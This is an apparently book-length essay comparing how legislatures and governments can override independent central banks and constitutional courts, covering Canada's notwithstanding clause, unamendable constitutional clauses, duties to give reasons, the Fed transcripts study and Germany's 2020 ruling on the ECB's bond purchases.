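The override procedure behind the Daimler decision is among the easiest to use. When the Cartel Office blocks a merger because it would create or strengthen a dominant company, the firms can ask the economics minister to allow it. The minister starts from the office's judgment about competition and weighs it against the merger's benefits for the whole economy. Before deciding, the minister must get an opinion from the Monopoly Commission, another independent body. Parliament does not have to vote. Majone reported in 1998 that ministers nevertheless used the power rarely, because the interference was visible to everyone and politically damaging.

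New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 gave the government a comparable power over monetary policy. The government could issue a formal order telling the central bank to pursue a different economic objective for up to 12 months, and could renew it. It had to publish the order and present it to parliament, but it did not need an emergency or a parliamentary vote.

Publicity deters overrides more in monetary policy than in merger cases, because only surprise inflation raises output. If a government announces a year of looser policy, workers and firms will raise wages and prices as soon as their contracts allow. An open override therefore gives up most of the benefit that tempted the government to break its promise, even though the procedure may look far too easy to use.

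The British version is stricter. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury may give the Bank directions on monetary policy only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them, and it must consult the governor first. The order giving the directions lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No Chancellor used the power in the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic. A government that simply wants more inflation can more easily change the Bank's target, which the Treasury sets.

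Before the euro, no German minister could order the Bundesbank to change an interest rate. But the bank's independence rested on an ordinary statute of 1957, and Majone concluded that in the long run it had to stay broadly in line with what elected politicians wanted. It still clashed openly with two chancellors, Konrad Adenauer and Helmut Schmidt. In 1990 a third, Helmut Kohl, imposed immediate monetary union with East Germany over the loud objections of the bank's president, Karl-Otto Pöhl. The Bundesbank kept control of interest rates and responded by holding them high. The high rates caused serious problems for other European governments, which had no vote in the Bundestag and so could not override either decision.

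A treaty establishes the European Central Bank's independence, and with minor exceptions, changing the bank's status requires the consent of every member state. The treaty also lets the bank make regulations that become law in the member states without involving any parliament, and it keeps the bank's finances outside the EU budget. The only formal duty of accountability Majone found was an annual report to the EU's political institutions.

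Unanimity gets harder to reach as more countries join. If each government had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to some change, independently of the others, all 15 EU members in 1998 would have agreed about 21 percent of the time. For today's 27 members the figure is about 6 percent. The real odds will differ because governments bargain, but each new member makes the bank's status more secure, even if nobody intended that.

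Majone saw some justification for this, because the new bank had to convince markets quickly that the euro would be as strong as the Deutsche Mark, and Europe had no government for it to answer to. But he thought a better design had been possible, and he warned that the bank's lack of democratic control was already becoming a serious issue. His own rule supports this criticism. The Bundesbank built its reputation under a law that a simple majority could change, which is good evidence that a central bank can be credible even if changing its law doesn't require unanimity.

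A country that cannot change the treaty can still leave it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on this in 1993, when it called the member states the "lords of the Treaties" and held that they had never given up the power to secede. Leaving restores a country's control over its money but does the country great harm, and the treaty stays the same for the remaining members.

### How legislators can prevail over a court

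When a court finds that a law breaches a basic right and the legislature disagrees, the legislature's options vary even more than they do with central banks.

| Country | How legislators can prevail | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | They can leave the law as it is, because courts may only declare it incompatible with human rights | None |
| Canada | An ordinary majority passes an Act that expressly overrides the right | Five years, renewable; some rights are exempt |
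| Israel | A majority of all members of parliament passes a law that expressly overrides the right | Four years; covers only the freedom to choose an occupation |
| United States | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states amend the constitution | No time limit |
| Spain, for its most protected provisions | Two-thirds of both houses vote for the change, an election follows, two-thirds of both new houses agree, and voters approve it in a referendum | No time limit |
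| Germany and India, for core principles | No amendment is lawful | Only a new constitution might do it |

Kumm (2017) argues in *Constitutional Courts and Legislatures* that good arrangements must avoid both ends of this range. Legislators must keep overall control of outcomes so that judges don't end up governing, but courts must be able to give people an effective remedy, or an elected majority can do what it likes to them. He therefore finds British courts too weak and the US Supreme Court too strong. His criticism of Britain may be a little harsh. A British court's declaration that a law is incompatible has no legal force, but it can be embarrassing to ignore, and governments have usually changed the law after one was made.

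The American amendment procedure shows how long a difficult override can take. Nackenoff's *The Place of Constitutional Courts in Regimes Embracing Popular Sovereignty* lists six constitutional amendments that reversed Supreme Court rulings. In 1970 the Court held that Congress could not lower the voting age for state elections, and an amendment lowered it in 1971. But reversing a ruling against a federal income tax took 18 years, and reversing one that had allowed poll taxes took 27. In 1875 the Court held that the constitution did not give women the vote. The amendment that did so came in 1920, too late for Virginia Minor, who had brought the case and died 26 years earlier.

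Legislators can also pass much the same law again and hope the court changes its mind. Kumm thinks this seldom works until new judges have joined the court, so its chances of success depend on how long judges serve.

Another option is to require more judges to agree before a court can strike down a law. In the US, five of the nine justices are enough. Germany generally requires five of eight, because a tied vote leaves the law in force, and South Korea requires six of nine. Kumm considers a qualified majority worth discussing, although a rule close to unanimity would let a government neutralise a court by appointing one or two allies. A qualified majority has an advantage over an override because it blocks the rulings on which judges are most divided and leaves the clearer ones secure.

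### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Canada has had an easy override for more than 40 years. Section 33 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms, usually called the notwithstanding clause, lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33* explains that the clause can override freedoms such as speech and religion, legal rights such as protection from arbitrary detention, and equality rights. Legislators can't use it against the right to vote, the right to move within Canada or language rights. Each declaration expires after five years unless the legislature enacts it again.

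*The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (Brosseau and Dodsworth, 2024) traces the clause to a bargain between the federal government and the provinces, whose talks had stalled in November 1981. Some provinces did not want judges to have the last word on rights, so Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to let legislatures override fundamental freedoms, but only if every override expired after five years. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg explained that the expiry would force legislators to reconsider each override, often after a change of government. Canadian legislatures normally cannot sit for longer than five years, so voters can replace the politicians who used the clause before the override comes up for renewal.

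The expiry date seems to have mattered at least once. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec could not ban languages other than French from commercial signs. Quebec used the clause to keep the ban for outdoor signs. When the declaration expired in 1993, the legislature did not renew it and replaced the ban with a requirement that French be "markedly predominant". Defenders of the ban needed a new majority to extend the override, whereas they could have kept a permanent one by doing nothing.

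The politicians who negotiated the clause expected legislatures to use it rarely and with broad public support, but Quebec, which had not agreed to the constitutional deal, put it into every law it passed from 1982 to 1985. After a quieter period, several provinces have returned to it in recent years. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Notwithstanding Clause*, Ontario used it in 2021 to revive a law that a court had struck down on free-speech grounds. The law limited what outside groups could spend on political advertising in the year before an election campaign. Using the override to protect such a law is awkward because the main safeguard on the override is the next election.

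Provinces now also use the clause before any court has ruled. Quebec did so in 2019 in a law known as Bill 21, which bans many public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, and it has since renewed the override once. On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld this use in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature needs neither an earlier ruling against it nor a pressing reason to use the clause. The civil liberties group CCLA (2026) said it was deeply disappointed and called for recognition of the law's harmful impact.

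Using the clause in advance reduces the political backlash that was supposed to restrain its use, because the government can say that no court has ever found a violation instead of having to tell voters why the judges were wrong. Nackenoff cites the legal scholar Mark Tushnet's warning that systems of this kind turn into plain parliamentary supremacy if legislatures routinely override courts.

The Canadian judges may have restored some of that political deterrent. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) reports that they also decided, by four votes to three, that a court may still declare a law inconsistent with the Charter when the notwithstanding clause protects it. The law would stay in force, as in Britain, but voters would know the judges' view before the renewal vote. Lawyers expect this to bring more challenges, according to *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers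 new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026).

The point isn't settled, however. In *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, Hartery (2026) doubts that it is a binding holding, because some of the four judges would have struck the law down on other grounds and so did not need to decide it. One of the four, Sheilah Martin, was due to leave the court on 30 November. Nine judges will hear a Saskatchewan case on the same question in March 2027.

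### How override affects a body's real power

These procedures matter even when nobody uses them, because they reduce what Stone Sweet calls a body's zone of discretion, which is its powers minus the means others have to reverse its decisions. He concludes that the harder it is to cancel a court's rulings by amendment, the more the court will determine how the constitution develops.

The framers of the euro modelled the European Central Bank on the Bundesbank, and the two had much the same job and similar instruments. The European bank had more discretion from its first day because politicians could not change its statute by a simple majority, as they could with the Bundesbank's.

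The subtraction is only a figure of speech, since nobody can measure a power and a control in the same units. It can also mislead if people count controls that exist only on paper. Canada's federal parliament has the same override as the provinces but had never used it as of December 2024. Federal politicians may agree with the judges, or they may think the override is too unpopular to use. In the second case, the court has nearly as much power over federal law as it would without the override.

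Vague text also widens an institution's zone of discretion, and Stone Sweet treats it as an implicit grant of further power. A vague mandate is therefore most dangerous when the institution holding it is also hard to override.

### Whether judges should have the last word

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) makes the best-known argument against letting judges prevail over elected legislatures. He opposes strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a law that the legislature has passed. He does not object to weaker systems like Britain's, or to courts that review the actions of officials.

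Part of his argument is that there is no reason to think courts protect rights better than democratic legislatures do. Judges spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of texts, which distracts them from the moral question. In the 1960s British members of parliament debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty directly, and reached liberal conclusions on all three. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935.

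The rest of Waldron's argument concerns procedure. People who disagree about rights need some way to settle what the law will be. In an election, everyone has an equal vote. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, but only a few unelected people take part. Waldron thinks this disregards everyone else's political equality. *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review* (Hutchinson, 2008) notes that he treats the arguments from results as inconclusive and the arguments from procedure as overwhelmingly on his side. A list of good rulings is therefore not enough to answer him.

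Waldron attaches four conditions to his argument against judicial review. A society's democratic institutions must be in reasonably good working order, and its courts must work properly. Most of its citizens must take rights seriously but disagree about what those rights are. He accepts that the argument may fail where these conditions are not met. He also allows that some countries may need judicial review because their legislatures have persistent problems with sex, race or religion.

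Defenders of courts usually start with minorities, because a majority may have no electoral reason to protect people it dislikes. Waldron rejects the claim that elected legislatures inevitably become tyrannical. He argues that if most voters care about rights, a group that loses a vote has not necessarily lost its rights, since either side may be wrong about what justice requires. But his argument depends heavily on citizens taking rights seriously, and they may take their own rights more seriously than those of a small, unpopular group.

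The main philosophical reply, *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (Fallon 2008), relies on a distinction between protecting rights too little and protecting them too much, and does not assume that judges are wiser than legislators. Two institutions that can each block a violation of rights will let fewer through than one. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new laws violate someone's rights, and that a court strikes down 6 of those 10 but also, by mistake, 9 of the 90 acceptable ones. Most of the laws it strikes down are acceptable, but the court is still worth having if letting a violation stand is more than one and a half times as bad as losing an acceptable law.

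This works well for laws that restrict liberty, such as rules on detention, but less well when there are rights on both sides. The labour laws that American judges struck down protected workers, and someone who thinks workers had a right to that protection will count those rulings as violations of rights too.

In *Democracy and Judicial Review*, the political philosopher Annabelle Lever argues that courts let individuals defend their rights against the government much as they would against each other, and that this is attractive whether or not it leads to better decisions. Courts do give citizens a hearing to which the government must respond, which a vote cannot. But a court that could only issue declarations would also provide such a hearing, so the argument does not clearly require that judges' decisions prevail over the government's.

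Issacharoff (2019), in *Judicial Review in Troubled Times*, argues that few countries have the well-functioning democratic institutions Waldron assumes, so Waldron's argument does not address the choice most societies face. He compares courts to central bankers, who resist politicians' demands for quick returns that the country cannot sustain. He thinks courts are most useful when they stop office-holders from making themselves harder to remove, an idea that builds on John Hart Ely's theory that judges should protect democratic competition. But he does not want courts to take over whenever legislatures do badly, and he resists the Brazilian justice Luís Roberto Barroso's view that special interests have distorted elected politics so much that courts should step in far more widely.

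Waldron can accept much of this, since he limited his argument to healthy democracies. A harder problem for Issacharoff is that courts may be weakest where he relies on them most, as Fidesz's takeover of Hungary's constitutional court showed. Courts probably do more good early in a decline, while politicians still expect to suffer politically for defying them.

The two positions also leave room for a division of labour in which elected politicians have the last word on most questions, as long as somebody else protects voters' ability to replace them. Canada has partly adopted this arrangement. Its notwithstanding clause lets legislatures override courts on many rights, but not on the right to vote. In the Bill 21 case, the judges upheld nearly all of the law but agreed unanimously that its ban on face coverings could not apply to members of Quebec's legislature, because the ban interfered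 with democratic rights that the clause does not cover.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments altogether. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law rules out any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or the division of the country into states, even if every member of both chambers voted for it. According to Stone Sweet, constitutions most often protect rights, parliamentary democracy and federalism in this way. Such clauses are the closest legal precedent for a permanent commitment.

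India's constitution contained no such clause. In 1973 its Supreme Court held, by seven votes to six, that parliament could not amend the constitution's "basic structure", and it left later judges to decide what that structure included. The ruling widened the judges' zone, in Stone Sweet's sense, by giving them a new power and removing the main control on their existing ones. It would have failed under a rule like South Korea's, which requires two-thirds of the judges to agree.

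In 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing her disputed election, and the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down that part of the amendment. Parliament then passed another amendment declaring that its power to amend had no limits, and the court struck that down in 1980. The 1975 case fits well with Issacharoff's argument that courts can protect democracy. But the doctrine would also protect a mistaken ruling, and Indian voters have no ordinary procedure for correcting one.

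The authority behind these clauses differs from that of an expert committee. Elected state parliaments chose the members of the assembly that wrote the Basic Law, then voted on the text. Framers like these were writing a whole constitution, and they mostly protected the conditions that let later citizens govern themselves. India is the better precedent for a permanent rule made by unelected specialists, because judges made the rule there. But those judges were interpreting a constitution that an assembly had adopted, and they claimed to be preserving its main features rather than choosing new ones.

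A new constitution can also replace the old one, together with its unamendable clauses. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law will cease to apply on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Spain has no unamendable clauses and instead requires parliament to approve a change once before an election and again after it, followed by a referendum. This procedure is slow enough to stop a short-lived majority but still lets a determined public change the constitution.

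Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution may discard everything in the old one. A common view is that the people's constituent power, their power to make a constitution, has no legal limits. Kumm objects that this power exists so that free and equal people can govern themselves, and that a constitution denying them self-government could not claim the authority of that power. His limit would protect democracy, but not a founding generation's opinions on other matters.

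In practice, unamendable clauses last only as long as people are willing to enforce them. The constitution of Honduras put its ban on presidential re-election beyond amendment, but the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. This dependence on judges and officials is a weakness when a clause protects democracy, but it has also kept every such clause from being permanent. A commitment enforced by AI systems might be permanent.

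## Publishing reasons and answering questions

Elected politicians need to know what an unelected body has done and why to decide sensibly whether to override it, replace its members or take back its powers. Tucker wants them to be able to judge the office-holders and, separately, the rules they work under. Suppose inflation stays at 2 percent for ten years while house prices double. The central bankers have done what the law required, so nobody should blame them for the house prices, but voters may decide that the law set the wrong goal.

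Legislators can judge office-holders by comparing their forecasts and decisions with what happened. To judge the rules, they also need to know how well the policy tools work and how much harm the underlying problem does. Under Tucker's principles in Money and Banking, independent agencies should publish research on both subjects, along with enough data for outsiders to check past forecasts. An agency has little reason to publish research suggesting that it should lose its powers, so the data are probably more useful than the research.

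### What a duty to give reasons sets off

Majone called a duty to give reasons the simplest and most effective way to make regulators more accountable. Much of its value comes from letting experts test the reasons, the public argue with them, and judges compare them with the statute and the evidence. Majone drew on the American political scientist Martin Shapiro, who also argued that officials who must explain a decision will probably make a more reasonable one.

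The strict procedures that American regulators had to follow grew largely out of the duty to give reasons. As environmental and safety regulation expanded in the 1960s and 1970s, judges built on the modest requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 until agencies had to support new rules with detailed records and findings. British regulators had an incentive to explain as little as possible, because judges could hardly review unwritten reasons.

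The treaties that founded the European Communities in the 1950s required the Communities' institutions to give reasons, although the member states' own laws then contained no general duty to do so. European judges later imposed the duty on national authorities too. In the *Heylens* case of 1987, French officials had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma without saying why, and the judges held that he could not defend his right to work in France unless he could find out the reasons. *Administrative Procedure Acts in Europe* (della Cananea and Parona, 2024) compares national laws and reports that the duty to give reasons seems to prevail everywhere, despite many other differences.

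Reasons are especially useful when a mandate is vague. The mandates of EU bank supervisors use phrases such as "financial stability", which mean little until somebody applies them to a particular bank. Mendes, in *The Foundations of the Duty to Give Reasons and a Normative Reconstruction*, argues that the officials who apply such phrases partly decide what the law means and which public interests it protects. Published reasons let outsiders see those choices. But judges usually read the reasons only to check that a decision was legal, and they try not to make the policy choice themselves. An agency can therefore satisfy a court and still leave the public unsure why it preferred one interest to another.

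Most of these arguments treat reasons as a means of controlling officials. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about people losing welfare benefits, when it required officials to give reasons to show that they had relied on the law and the evidence from the hearing. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, thinks this view misses the most important ground for the duty, which is that officials who coerce people without explanation treat them as objects to manage and deny that they can reason for themselves. If control were the only purpose, a legislature could drop the duty once it found an easier way to control officials. On Mashaw's view, officials owe an explanation even to people who cannot punish them. That would include later generations, who could read a committee's reasons but not question its members, and who might not be able to follow the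 reasons if an AI system had supplied them.

### Informing, answering and facing consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing reasons does not by itself make anyone accountable in this sense, because nobody in particular has to examine them.

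The consequences can be informal, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman who exposes waste often cannot punish anyone, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Bovens requires only that some consequence be possible, since otherwise the actor is just supplying information.

| | Independent central banks | Constitutional courts |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Targets, forecasts, minutes and, at some banks, individual votes | Written judgments, in some countries with dissents |
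| Answering questions | Testimony to legislators, press conferences, open letters after a missed target | Very little after a ruling |
| Facing consequences | Lost reputation, no second term, a new mandate | Criticism, and an override or amendment where the constitution allows one |

Britain's open letters show how publishing reasons and answering questions can work together. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor of the Bank of England must write to the Chancellor to explain why, what the Bank is doing about it and when inflation should return to target. The governor must write again if inflation is still that far off three months later. The Chancellor replies in public but cannot fine or dismiss anyone. Andrew Bailey wrote a series of these letters from 2021 onwards and remained governor. The penalty is mostly embarrassment, which works only on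 officials who care about their reputations, as Tucker's principles assume they do.

The chair of the Federal Reserve has to testify before Congress twice a year. Legislators can ask about anything, including individual decisions, but they can't order a different interest rate. If the answers don't satisfy them, they can change the law.

Accountability also requires someone to blame. The European Commission's *The issues of the agencies* (2002) records a debate that year in which Majone said that a specific person in each agency, normally the director, should answer for its mistakes. He criticised the EU's food safety system, in which an agency assessed the risks and the Commission decided what to do about them. The Commission lacked the expertise to question the agency's scientific choices, so it was unclear who would take responsibility if something went wrong.

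Tucker's preference for committees seems to conflict with this, because a committee spreads responsibility among its members. The Fed and the Bank of England both publish each member's vote, which mostly removes the conflict because legislators can judge members individually. But published votes also make it easier for politicians to intimidate members. The European Central Bank has traditionally kept individual votes secret, partly to protect the heads of national central banks, such as Italy's or Germany's, from political pressure at home.

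Courts explain their decisions at greater length than central banks do. When judges write out their reasons, they sometimes find that they cannot justify a conclusion that seemed right in discussion. Where a court publishes dissents, outvoted judges also have a strong reason to expose weak points in the majority's argument, as Sotomayor did in *Slaughter*. Germany's constitutional judges have been free to publish dissents since 1970, whereas the EU's Court of Justice publishes neither dissents nor votes.

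But constitutional judges deliberate in secret, and although they may question the parties at a public hearing, no parliamentary committee can summon them afterwards to defend a ruling. German justices also have little to fear from an unpopular decision, because they cannot serve a second term. By Bovens's definition they are barely accountable for their rulings, however carefully they explain them. A defender of courts can answer that a judge who had to satisfy the majority could not protect anyone from that majority, which is a good reason to accept less accountability.

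### The Fed's transcripts

Openness can also change how officials talk to one another. In 1993 Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, told a congressional committee that rate-setters needed to test half-formed ideas in private. He said that if they had to worry about publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

An accident soon allowed economists to check this. Since the 1970s, Fed staff had taped the meetings of the rate-setting Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes, but before recording over them, the staff typed up nearly every word and kept the transcripts. Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, while Henry B. Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, was pressing for more openness. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after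 a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, treated the discovery as a natural experiment. The change came from outside and surprised most members, so it was not a response to problems with their discussions. The economists compared the four years before it with the four years after, focusing on the 19 members who were serving at the time.

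Some of their measures were counts of words, statements, questions and numerals. To measure content, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. They settled on 40 topics, such as inflation and trade, and estimated how much of each member's speech went to each one. This let them measure how many topics a member covered and how closely these matched those of colleagues. An earlier researcher had read the transcripts and recorded who disagreed aloud with Greenspan. The economists used that record to estimate, from a member's mix of topics, how likely the member was to be disagreeing.

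They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the state of the economy, largely from prepared material. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others reacted.

After 1993 the meetings became more scripted. In the policy discussion, the average member spoke at greater length but asked fewer questions and made about one fewer statement than the earlier average of 6.3. Hansen and colleagues cite a similar finding from *The effect of "sunshine" on policy deliberation*, in which Woolley and Gardner counted fewer speakers per 100 words of transcript.

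These averages might reflect other changes in the mid-1990s, such as the state of the economy. The economists therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Publication should affect newcomers more, because outsiders know less about them and they have more to gain from making a good impression. In the discussion of the economy, publication increased a newcomer's use of numerals by 4.2 more per meeting than it did for a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, compared with an average of only 8.3 before 1993. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly. In the policy discussion, however, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and seemed less willing to disagree with Greenspan. When the economists ran the same test with an invented discovery date in 1990, they found almost none of these effects.

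To compare the gain in preparation with the loss from conformity, the economists measured members' influence with a method similar to Google's for ranking web pages. Members scored highly if colleagues, particularly influential ones, later took up their topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, so the economists concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

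The economists acknowledge that this does not prove interest-rate decisions improved. People can take up a colleague's topic without learning anything useful from it. The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker than the rest, because it was no longer statistically significant when the economists used 70 topics instead of 40, or when they relied directly on the earlier researcher's record of disagreements.

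The committee's formal votes changed more. Figures in Calomiris (2020) imply that Fed governors dissented 204 times from 1957 to 1993 and four times in the next 20 years. The presidents of the regional reserve banks dissented 72 times in those 20 years. Calomiris thinks members were settling potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The Fed had published its votes long before 1993, so publishing transcripts explains at most part of the change. Governors' habit of voting together has since weakened, and in July 2025 two of them dissented from the same decision for the first time since 1993.

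The evidence supports keeping some discussion private, but much less than Greenspan wanted. The Bank of England found a sensible compromise after a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed. The Bank's rate-setters had been debating freely one day and reading out prepared statements the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the prepared statements after eight years, while keeping the free debate private. This gives members a reason to prepare their arguments well and still lets them think aloud. Judges similarly deliberate in private and publish their reasons.

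A delay of several years in publishing transcripts does little harm when a committee meets every few weeks, because outsiders can use what they learn to judge its later decisions. The same delay would be much worse for a body that made one permanent decision, since the transcripts would appear too late for anyone to act on them. Such a body would have to publish its reasons, and let others challenge them, before the decision took effect.

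### A court rejects a central bank's reasons

In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) started its Public Sector Purchase Programme, under which the euro area's central banks bought government bonds to raise inflation towards the ECB's target. By November 2019 the purchases had reached about €2.1 trillion. Several Germans complained to their country's Federal Constitutional Court that the ECB had gone beyond monetary policy, and that the German government and parliament should have objected.

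German judges have authority over German institutions but no direct authority over the European Central Bank. They read the right to vote in the Basic Law as a right to elect a parliament with real power. If an EU body takes powers that the member states never gave it, German voters lose some of that right, and their government and parliament have a duty to act.

The judges first put the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which found the programme lawful in December 2018. On 5 May 2020, the German judges refused by seven votes to one to follow that answer. Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020) calls their ruling unprecedented. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) explains that the judges did not consider themselves bound by the Court of Justice's judgment because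 they found its reasoning on one point incomprehensible. They held that both that judgment and the central bank's decisions exceeded the powers granted by the EU treaties.

The dispute was about proportionality. German lawyers usually say that a proportionate measure must be suitable for its purpose, be no more intrusive than necessary, and not cause side effects that outweigh its benefits. The central bank had addressed the first two requirements by saying that inflation was still too low and that no milder tool would do. The judges found no sign that it had weighed the benefits against the side effects.

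The judges listed many side effects of the purchases. They let governments borrow more cheaply and improved the finances of commercial banks. They also reduced the returns on people's savings, affected tenants and property owners, and kept companies in business that would otherwise have failed. The judges worried too that the programme might grow so large that the central bank could no longer end it without endangering the currency union. They thought the programme needed more justification the larger it became and the longer it lasted.

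Proportionality mattered so much because the treaties leave most economic policy to the member states. A central bank that ignored the economic effects of its decisions could take over much of that policy while calling it monetary policy. The Court of Justice had asked only whether the bank had made a "manifest" error, and the German judges thought such a lenient test would let the bank gradually widen its own powers.

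The judges said they could not tell, without the bank's reasoning, whether the purchases had done more harm than good. Tosato (2020), in *The Decision of the German Constitutional Court*, stresses that the judges did not definitively condemn the programme. They also rejected the complaint that the bank was illegally financing governments.

The judges could not order the European Central Bank (ECB) to explain itself, so they put pressure on it through the Bundesbank. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part in the programme after three months, and plan to sell the bonds it already held, unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing that the side effects were not disproportionate. The judges also required the German government and parliament to press for that assessment.

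The ECB (2020) said on the day of the ruling that it took note of the decision and remained fully committed to its mandate. According to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*, the Court of Justice restated three days later that only it could declare that an EU institution had broken EU law, and the Commission's president said that the Court of Justice always had the final word.

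The dispute ended without either side formally giving way. The Governing Council discussed the programme's benefits and side effects in June and published an account. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents, some confidential, to the German government and parliament. On 2 July a large majority of the Bundestag declared the assessment adequate, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. Some of the complainants went back to the court, but in April 2021 the judges declined to order anything more. The Commission then opened proceedings against Germany over the 2020 ruling. It closed them that December, after the German government had formally recognised the primacy of EU law and promised to use all available means to prevent a repeat.

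The ruling had some of the effects Majone expected from a duty to give reasons. The bank explained more than before, a parliament debated the explanation, and in 2021 the bank wrote proportionality into its monetary policy strategy. But outsiders could not check the confidential documents, so they had to take part of the explanation on trust.

Many critics thought the German judges should not have decided the question. If national courts could reject Court of Justice rulings, EU law would mean different things in different countries. The judges recognised this danger and said that such cases should remain rare. But Poland's government, which was resisting EU rulings about its own courts, welcomed the decision.

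The judges' own reasons were not easy to follow either. Mayer (2020), a legal scholar, starts an article on the ruling by trying to say what the court decided, corrects the attempt, and then writes "Let me try again." The justice who voted against the ruling published no dissent, so readers could not learn the justice's objection.

The weighing itself is also open to criticism, because the treaties put price stability first but do not say how much loss to savers would be too much. By asking for that comparison, the judges invited unelected officials to make the kind of distributive choice that Tucker wants to reserve for politicians. The judges could answer that the purchases affected savers and tenants whether or not anyone compared the effects, and that a written comparison gives parliaments something to object to. But parliaments can do little about their objections, because changing the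 bank's mandate requires the consent of every member state.

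## Results: what independence has achieved

Published reasons show outsiders what a central bank or a court was trying to do, but not whether it succeeded. Results are better documented for central banks, because economists have compared inflation under more and less independent banks for over thirty years. Scholars of courts have had more trouble measuring success, partly because they disagree about what counts as success.

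### How to score a central bank's independence

Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, compares the legal independence of central banks by scoring each bank's legislation on 42 questions. The data cover 155 countries and start in 1923. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more independence. Romelli averages the scores within each of six groups of questions, then averages the groups.

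| Group | Questions | Example | Share of the total score for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor and board | 14 | How long is the governor's term? | 1.2% |
| Monetary policy and conflicts | 5 | Who has final authority over monetary policy? | 3.3% |
| Objectives | 1 | What is the bank's legal goal? | 16.7% |
| Lending to the government | 8 | Is there a limit on direct credit? | 2.1% |
| Finances | 12 | Does the bank approve its own budget? | 1.4% |
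| Reporting | 2 | Must the bank publish financial statements? | 8.3% |

The index gives each group of questions equal weight, so individual questions have different weights. The bank's legal goal makes up a sixth of the total score, while the rule on dismissing board members, which was at issue in the Cook ruling, makes up just over a hundredth. If Congress let the president dismiss the Fed's chair and every other governor at will, the Fed's score would fall by at most 0.024. Readers who think protection from dismissal matters most therefore have reason to treat the index with some caution.

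Romelli counted 370 reforms that changed a central bank's independence between 1923 and 2023. Of these, 279 increased it and 91 reduced it. Reform slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, but from 2016 onwards independence rose 35 times and fell seven times.

### Inflation before and after reform

Larry Summers helped popularize the argument that independent central banks keep inflation low, though he later came to doubt it. In 1993 he and Alberto Alesina compared an early index of central bank independence with average inflation in 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and averaged about 3 percent inflation. Spain and New Zealand had the least independent banks and averaged about 8 percent. Growth and unemployment were no worse where banks were independent, so low inflation did not seem to harm either.

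Sixteen countries are not many, and Switzerland differs from Spain in much more than its central bank. Later researchers therefore followed the same countries through time, which became possible once enough of them had changed their laws. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, used 5,141 yearly observations from 134 countries between 1972 and 2023. In simplified form, their main equation is

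inflation = β × (last year's independence) + γ₁ × (last year's inflation) + … + γ₄ × (inflation four years ago) + other influences

The other influences include public debt, trade, the exchange rate system and the quality of democracy. There is also a constant for each country, to account for anything about it that never changes, and one for each year, to account for anything that affected every country at once.

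The γ terms matter because inflation tends to persist. If they add up to P, a lasting increase in independence changes inflation by β in the first year and by β/(1 − P) in the long run. In rich countries P is about 0.65, so raising a central bank's independence score from 0.25 to 0.75 lowers inflation by about 1.3 percentage points in the first year and about 3.7 points (1.3/0.35) in the long run. In developing countries the long-run reduction is about 10 points. Nearly all of the effect occurs within ten years.

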